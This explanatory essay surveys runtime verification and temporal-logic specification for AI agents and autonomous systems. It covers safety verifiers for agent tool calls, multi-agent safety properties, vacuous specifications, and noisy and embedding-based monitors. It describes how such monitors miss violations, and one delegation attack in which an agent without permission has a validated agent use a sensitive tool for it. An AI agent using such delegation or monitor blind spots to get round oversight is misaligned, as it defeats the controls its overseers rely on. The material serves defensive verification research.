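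Agents had difficulty recovering from a rejected call. In runs with an intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task 21% of the time in the simpler domain and almost never in complex retail tasks. The extra checking also multiplied the amount of text that the models processed by between 2.0 and 2.8, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

The 94% is the highest interception rate in the study, whereas the 5% describes most of its settings, so they may not come from the same experiment. The paper is also inconsistent about what the 94% measures. According to the abstract, the system intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but according to the introduction, it intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs. The second claim is weaker because a run counts if the verifier rejects just one forbidden call, even if it lets others through.

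Triad-Safety also does not always block the proposals it rejects. After three failed attempts in one turn, it executes the last proposal anyway so that the run can continue. Sah and colleagues count any resulting violation as unsafe, so this does not inflate the safety figures, but it means the study did not measure the effect of strict blocking.

The result therefore applies to small models in two kinds of customer service, with a verifier that is a language model and can misjudge a call. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and note that nobody has replicated it independently.

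The Agent-C study is partly comparable, since it used the same two groups of tasks and also tested a small model, Qwen3-8B. With Agent-C, this model's rate of safe completion rose from 11.3% to 42.1% in retail tasks and from 12.0% to 39.3% in airline tasks. With DynaGuard, which, like Triad-Safety, relies on a language model's judgement, the rate fell to 7.2% in retail but rose to 16.8% in airline tasks. Blocking therefore need not cause low completion. An imprecise verifier may be part of the cause, but the studies also used different agents, simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so the comparison cannot confirm this.

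### Thirty properties for systems of agents

The rules so far apply to one agent and its tools. In larger systems, a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes 30 temporal properties for such systems, 16 for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task from creation to completion, failure or cancellation.

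| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 12 | Every user request eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 10 | The host calls an outside agent or tool only if it has passed validation |
| Transition constraints | 3 | If a sub-task fails and has no fallback, the next step is a retry, an error or cancellation |
| Fairness | 2 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
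| Reachability | 2 | The host can reach a state in which it replies to the user |
| Completeness | 1 | Every request eventually leads to a plan or to a clarification of what the user wants |

Fifteen of the properties, including those on fairness and completeness, have the response form AG(p → AF q), so a monitor can never detect a violation of them in a run. It can detect violations of the 13 safety properties and transition constraints. The two reachability properties concern what the system could do, so checking them requires a model of the system.

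Allegrini and colleagues also argue that the properties would limit attacks at four points in the system. They assume that the validation module correctly decides whether an outside agent or tool is trustworthy, so the hardest judgement is left untested. The properties are requirements, and stating them does not show that any existing system satisfies them.

The paper describes an attack that even a perfect validation module would not prevent. An agent without access to a sensitive tool asks a second agent, which has access, to use the tool for it. If both agents have passed validation, the attack satisfies the validation rule. A rule against this attack would have to bind the permission to the agent that made the original request, much as the deletion rule binds an approval to a file.

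Some of the formulas need revision. For example, the formula for the property that it is "always possible" for the host to reach a reply is EF reply, which requires only that a reply be possible from the starting state. The stated meaning requires AG EF reply, the same form as the shutdown requirement.

Three of the properties also conflict when a sub-task fails permanently. Allegrini and colleagues use the example of a financial planner in which one agent gathers market data, a second calculates the risk and a third makes the investment. The properties would conflict if the first agent failed permanently.

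1. A sub-task may start only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete, so the second and third agents never start.
2. The host may reply only after every sub-task has started, so it may never reply.
3. Every user request must eventually get a response.

A host that cannot replace its plan must break one of these rules, and even telling the user that the task has failed would break the second. A model checker would find this conflict in any model that lets a sub-task fail permanently, but a test in which every agent completes its sub-task would miss it.

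## How a satisfied specification can still be wrong

A set of rules can be free of conflicts, and every run can satisfy them, yet the system may still be dangerous. Consider a car with the rule

G(obstacle → brake),

where obstacle is true when the car's detector reports an obstacle. If the detector is broken and never reports anything, the left side of the implication is always false. The car then satisfies the rule even as it drives into a wall.

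Three cars can satisfy this rule on every run and still crash:

- Car A has the broken detector.
- Car B's detector reports vehicles reliably but misses pedestrians in the dark.
- Car C's detector is perfect, but the car only touches its brakes lightly when an obstacle appears, and hits it.

Car A satisfies the rule vacuously, meaning the rule holds whether or not the car ever brakes. Car B brakes for the obstacles it detects, but the proposition `obstacle` does not match the world. In car C the proposition is accurate, but the formula does not require the car to stop in time, which is presumably what its author intended.

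### Vacuity and other checks on formulas

In *Specification*, Rozier describes vacuity checking as a test of whether part of a formula affects whether the system satisfies it. In a rule that requires a car to brake for obstacles, a checker can test `brake` by replacing it with `false`. This gives G(obstacle → false), which is equivalent to G ¬obstacle and means that no obstacle ever appears. If the system satisfies this formula, braking made no difference to the original result. Otherwise, the checker returns a run that contains an obstacle, and the engineer can inspect how the car responds.

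The vacuity check exposes car A, but not B or C, and only if the model includes A's broken detector. A design model would usually let obstacle become true at any step, so the rule would pass the check even though the real car never reacts to anything. A monitor on the road can instead count how often obstacle has been true. A count of zero after 10,000 km of city traffic is a reason to inspect the detector. But vacuity is not always a fault, since a building without fires satisfies G(fire → alarm) vacuously.

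Rozier lists three other automatic checks. The first tests satisfiability, and she recommends running it on each formula, on its negation and on all the formulas together. If no run satisfies φ, no system can meet the requirement, and if no run satisfies ¬φ, every system meets it. A model checker can run this test on a universal model, in which every proposition may take any value at every step. The engineer enters ¬φ as the requirement, and any counterexample is a run that satisfies φ. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for STL formulas with time limits.

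The second check, realizability, is stricter. Suppose somebody adds the rule G(tailgated → ¬brake), which forbids the car to brake when another vehicle is close behind. Some runs satisfy both rules because the car never meets an obstacle while a vehicle is close behind. But whether that happens depends on the traffic, so no controller can guarantee both rules. Checking realizability takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

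The third check, coverage, looks for behaviour that no formula constrains. If all the rules concern braking, for example, the car can steer in any way without violating them.

Car C's rule passes the first two checks and the vacuity check. If the model includes braking force, a coverage check might show that no formula constrains it. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the problem by reading the formula.

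### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested how well people read and write LTL. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The team used the most revealing questions in three later rounds, with 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers the same year, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. All the researchers had used or studied LTL, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants judged whether a run satisfies a formula, and translated formulas into English and English into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

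| Task | Errors, students 2021 | Errors, researchers | Errors, students 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a run | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row includes only the answers that the team traced to a particular misconception, so the full error rates may be slightly higher. Writing formulas was by far the hardest task, and every later check depends on it.

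The most common writing error was a missing G. Someone who wants the car to brake whenever there is an obstacle might write only obstacle → brake, which constrains only the first state. The following run satisfies that formula, although the car never brakes:

| Position | obstacle | brake | obstacle → brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true |
| 1, then repeated | true | false | false |

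The formula is true of the run because it is true at position 0. With G in front, it would be false.

Another error concerns F. Asked to express that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first, some participants wrote F(red ∧ XG ¬red). They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first state in which red is on. But F accepts any later state, as a run with two flashes shows:

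| Position | red | XG ¬red | red ∧ XG ¬red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | true |
| 3, then repeated | false | true | false |

The last column is true at position 2, so this run satisfies the formula even though the light was on twice. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ XG ¬red), which also rules out earlier flashes. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

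The most common mistake in reading formulas was to take U (until) for W (weak until). About half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 made it at least once. A reader who makes this mistake would think that stopped U ¬person_near holds when the delivery robot waits forever for a pedestrian who never leaves, even though U requires the pedestrian to leave eventually.

The paper mistakenly describes G red U ¬red, a formula that several students wrote, as unsatisfiable. Any run that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because U holds immediately when its right side is true.

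The students all took the same course at one university, and the formulas had no practical context. They also worked without a model checker, which might have caught some of the errors. But a model checker does not help if the same misunderstanding is in both the formula and the system, because the system then satisfies the formula and there is no counterexample.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people, some of whom had no training in formal methods, could use temporal specifications to judge whether behaviour that meets the specification is what they want from a system. They concluded that such specifications are not inherently interpretable by humans, and that experts overestimated how interpretable the specifications are. An expert's confidence that they have read a formula correctly is therefore weak evidence that it is the right formula.

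### Translation by language models

According to Dantas and colleagues, when leading language models translate ordinary English into LTL, they produce syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture the intended requirement. No study they reviewed reported a rate of these semantic errors below 10% for open-ended tasks.

Their survey also gives a more precise figure, that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations are semantically correct. This figure comes from a single benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) rather than temporal logic. A PDDL problem file lists the objects in a planning task, the starting state and the goal. The benchmark compares each generated file with a correct one and accepts it only if both describe the same problem, though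 their wording may differ.

| GPT-4o's files on the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Syntactically valid | 96.1% |
| Solvable by a planning program | 94.4% |
| Equivalent to the correct file | 24.8% |

The 34.2% comes from the best model after additional training on the task, a version of Gemma 2. Both models date from 2024, and the benchmark covers only three simple domains, such as stacking blocks. A large share of the errors occurred because the models declared types for objects in domains that do not use types. For these reasons, 34.2% is a poor estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate a safety rule into LTL. The gap between the last two rows is more instructive because it shows that nearly 70% of GPT-4o's files described a problem that a planner could solve but that differed from the one in the text. A test of whether the planner succeeds would have accepted these files.

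The same can happen in temporal logic. "If there is an obstacle, the car must brake for two seconds" should become

G(obstacle → G[0,2] brake).

A model that writes F[0,2] instead of G[0,2] also produces a valid formula, but a car can satisfy it by touching its brakes once, 1.5 seconds after the obstacle appears. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a closed-loop framework for translation into STL, uses a form of the logic in which every temporal operator has an explicit interval, with [0,∞) for "no limit". Explicit intervals make a missing deadline harder to overlook, but they do not prevent a model from confusing F with G.

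*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that language-model translations still need accurate human supervision. Human supervisors can also make mistakes. The researchers in Greenman's study misread 15% of the formulas they translated into English.

Dantas and colleagues describe two tools that make supervision easier. One asks the user about ambiguous requirements, and the other splits a complex requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce semantic errors but don't eliminate them.

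Another remedy is to show the user example runs. Given two candidate formulas φ₁ and φ₂, a satisfiability checker can look for a run that satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁. For the braking rule, it could find the run with the single touch of the brakes, and the user would only need to decide whether that run is acceptable. The table of error rates supports this approach, because participants judged runs far more accurately than they wrote formulas. Greenman and colleagues also suggest that asking for example runs might have prevented one of the errors they saw. Eight participants read G(red → (X ¬red ∧ XX red)) as "red blinks forever", although a light that never comes on satisfies it vacuously. Example runs cannot help if all the candidates contain the same mistake, because no run will then distinguish them.

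*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts requirements in structured English, a restricted form of the language, and automatically translates them into temporal logic. Each permitted sentence has a fixed meaning, so the translation is unambiguous. The user can still pick the wrong sentence, as with the "between" scope that leaves a drone's camera unrestricted if the drone never flies out.

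### Monitoring through a noisy channel

A correct formula still gives wrong verdicts if its propositions do not match the world, as in car B. The channel between the system and its monitor is one source of error. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost data from drones can cause spurious readings.

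The logic EDMon extends LTL with operators for four kinds of noise. Stutter repeats an item in the trace, loss removes one, reordering swaps two neighbouring items, and corruption replaces one item with another. The table applies each to the rule ¬movement W approval, on one trace that satisfies the rule and one that violates it.

| Noise | Received instead of "approval, movement" | Verdict | Received instead of "movement, approval" | Verdict |
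|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | approval, movement | satisfied | movement, approval | violated |
| Stutter | approval, approval, movement | satisfied | movement, movement, approval | violated |
| Loss | movement | violated | approval | satisfied |
| Reordering | movement, approval | violated | approval, movement | satisfied |
| Corruption | nothing, movement | violated | nothing, approval | satisfied |

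Stutter leaves both verdicts correct, while each of the other kinds can cause a false alarm and hide a real violation. However, stutter can change the verdict for some formulas. For example, X approval is true of "nothing, approval" but false of "nothing, nothing, approval".

EDMon can express two questions that Ferguson and colleagues identify as central to research on noisy monitoring: which requirements are immune to a given kind of noise, and for which requirements a monitor on a noisy channel remains trustworthy. The operators can be combined, so two corruption operators in sequence stand for at most two corrupted items. Some such limit is essential because unlimited corruption can turn any trace into any other of the same length, and a monitor could then determine only how many items it had received.

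The answers depend on correctly identifying the kinds of noise in the channel. Retransmitting lost messages would not help car B, because its detector never produces the correct report.

### Propositions defined by reference images

For a robot that works from camera images, even a simple proposition such as "the gripper is holding the object" usually requires a separate detector. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead define such propositions by example. Their method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Encoders trained on many images tend to give similar scenes similar embeddings.

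The engineer supplies one or more reference images of the situation. If z is the embedding of the current image and the z_g are those of the reference images, the proposition is true when

min d(z, z_g) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance and ε a threshold. In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the engineer combines such propositions with U, F and G as in LTL. In one example, the references show an object that the robot has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four images the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three distances are within the threshold and the fourth is not, so G not_grasped is false. In the fourth image the robot has indeed grasped the object.

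The threshold determines which errors the monitor makes. Kapoor and colleagues choose it in two ways, using runs in which they know when the proposition is true. One is to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the monitor's positive reports that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it reports).

The other, conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee. For each of n calibration runs, one finds the largest distance among the images in which the proposition is actually true. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n distances, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the accepted error rate. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, k is 18. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the situation in every image where it is present.

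This guarantee covers only recall. A threshold so large that the proposition is always true would also give perfect recall. High recall suits a proposition such as "an obstacle is near", because missing a case is dangerous. It is the wrong goal for "the path is clear", because a monitor that recognises every clear path may also accept some blocked ones.

The team first tested ETL on 100 simulated trajectories of a small car. The F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85 for reaching a goal, avoiding a region and doing both, and the monitor agreed with the true state more than 96% of the time. When an event is rare, even a poor monitor can have high agreement. If the car is at its goal in 5% of the images, a monitor that never reports the goal agrees 95% of the time. Switching to the conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

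On three simulated tasks with robot arms, ETL's average F1 score was 0.817, slightly above the 0.790 of the better of two existing methods. Its scores varied widely, from 0.593 for sorting blocks to 0.961 for picking up and placing an object. In the last test, which used recordings of real robots performing tasks in several phases, ETL scored 0.813 and identified the order of the phases correctly in four of five recordings. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, scored 0.390, but five recordings are a small sample, and the version tested was a small 2024 model with 2 billion parameters.

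ETL failed on the recording in which different phases had similar embeddings. The method assumes that the encoder separates the situations that matter, that the reference images represent them well, and that future runs resemble the calibration runs. If a threshold was calibrated in daylight, its guarantee does not extend to night. If the encoder places a dark street with a pedestrian close to an empty one, an ETL monitor makes the same mistake as car B's detector. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that such propositions are not yet fully interpretable, so readers cannot tell from the formula exactly which situations count as "grasped".

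### Specification as a bottleneck

Rozier calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. In one study of an automated air traffic control system, preparing the inputs took over 100 person-hours, while the model checker ran for less than 10 hours. A later study of many possible designs took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 checks, which ran for about five minutes each on average, or 135 hours in total. But the inputs include the system models as well as the formulas, so these figures do not show how much of the work went into specification alone.

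According to Rozier, some critical NASA systems never have requirements that a formal methods researcher would recognise as formal. In others, a single sentence may mix what the system should do with how it works and why it complies with a regulation. One proposed shortcut is specification mining, in which a program extracts rules from an existing system. A rule mined from car A might be G ¬obstacle ("obstacle" is never true), which car A satisfies. Mining describes what a system does, so somebody still has to decide whether the system should behave that way.

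Luckcuck emphasises that writing requirements in a formal notation lets designers state them unambiguously before they build anything. He cites a survey of industrial projects in which formalising requirements was the most frequently used formal technique. Estimates that Rozier cites support starting early, because they suggest that 70% of faults arise in the early design phases but only 3.5% are found there, and that removing a fault at the end can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much. If writing a formula forces a team to settle an ambiguous requirement before it builds the system, many of the hours Rozier counts may be well spent.

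One person can formalise an ambiguous sentence without noticing the ambiguity. Greenman and colleagues asked participants to express requirements such as "Blue will turn on". They meant F blue, which is already true if the light is on at the start. Some students reasonably took "turn on" to mean that the light is off at first and wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue. Comparing many people's formulas for the same sentence revealed the ambiguity. A design team could do the same by having two engineers formalise each critical rule independently, then using a satisfiability checker to look for a run on which their formulas differ.
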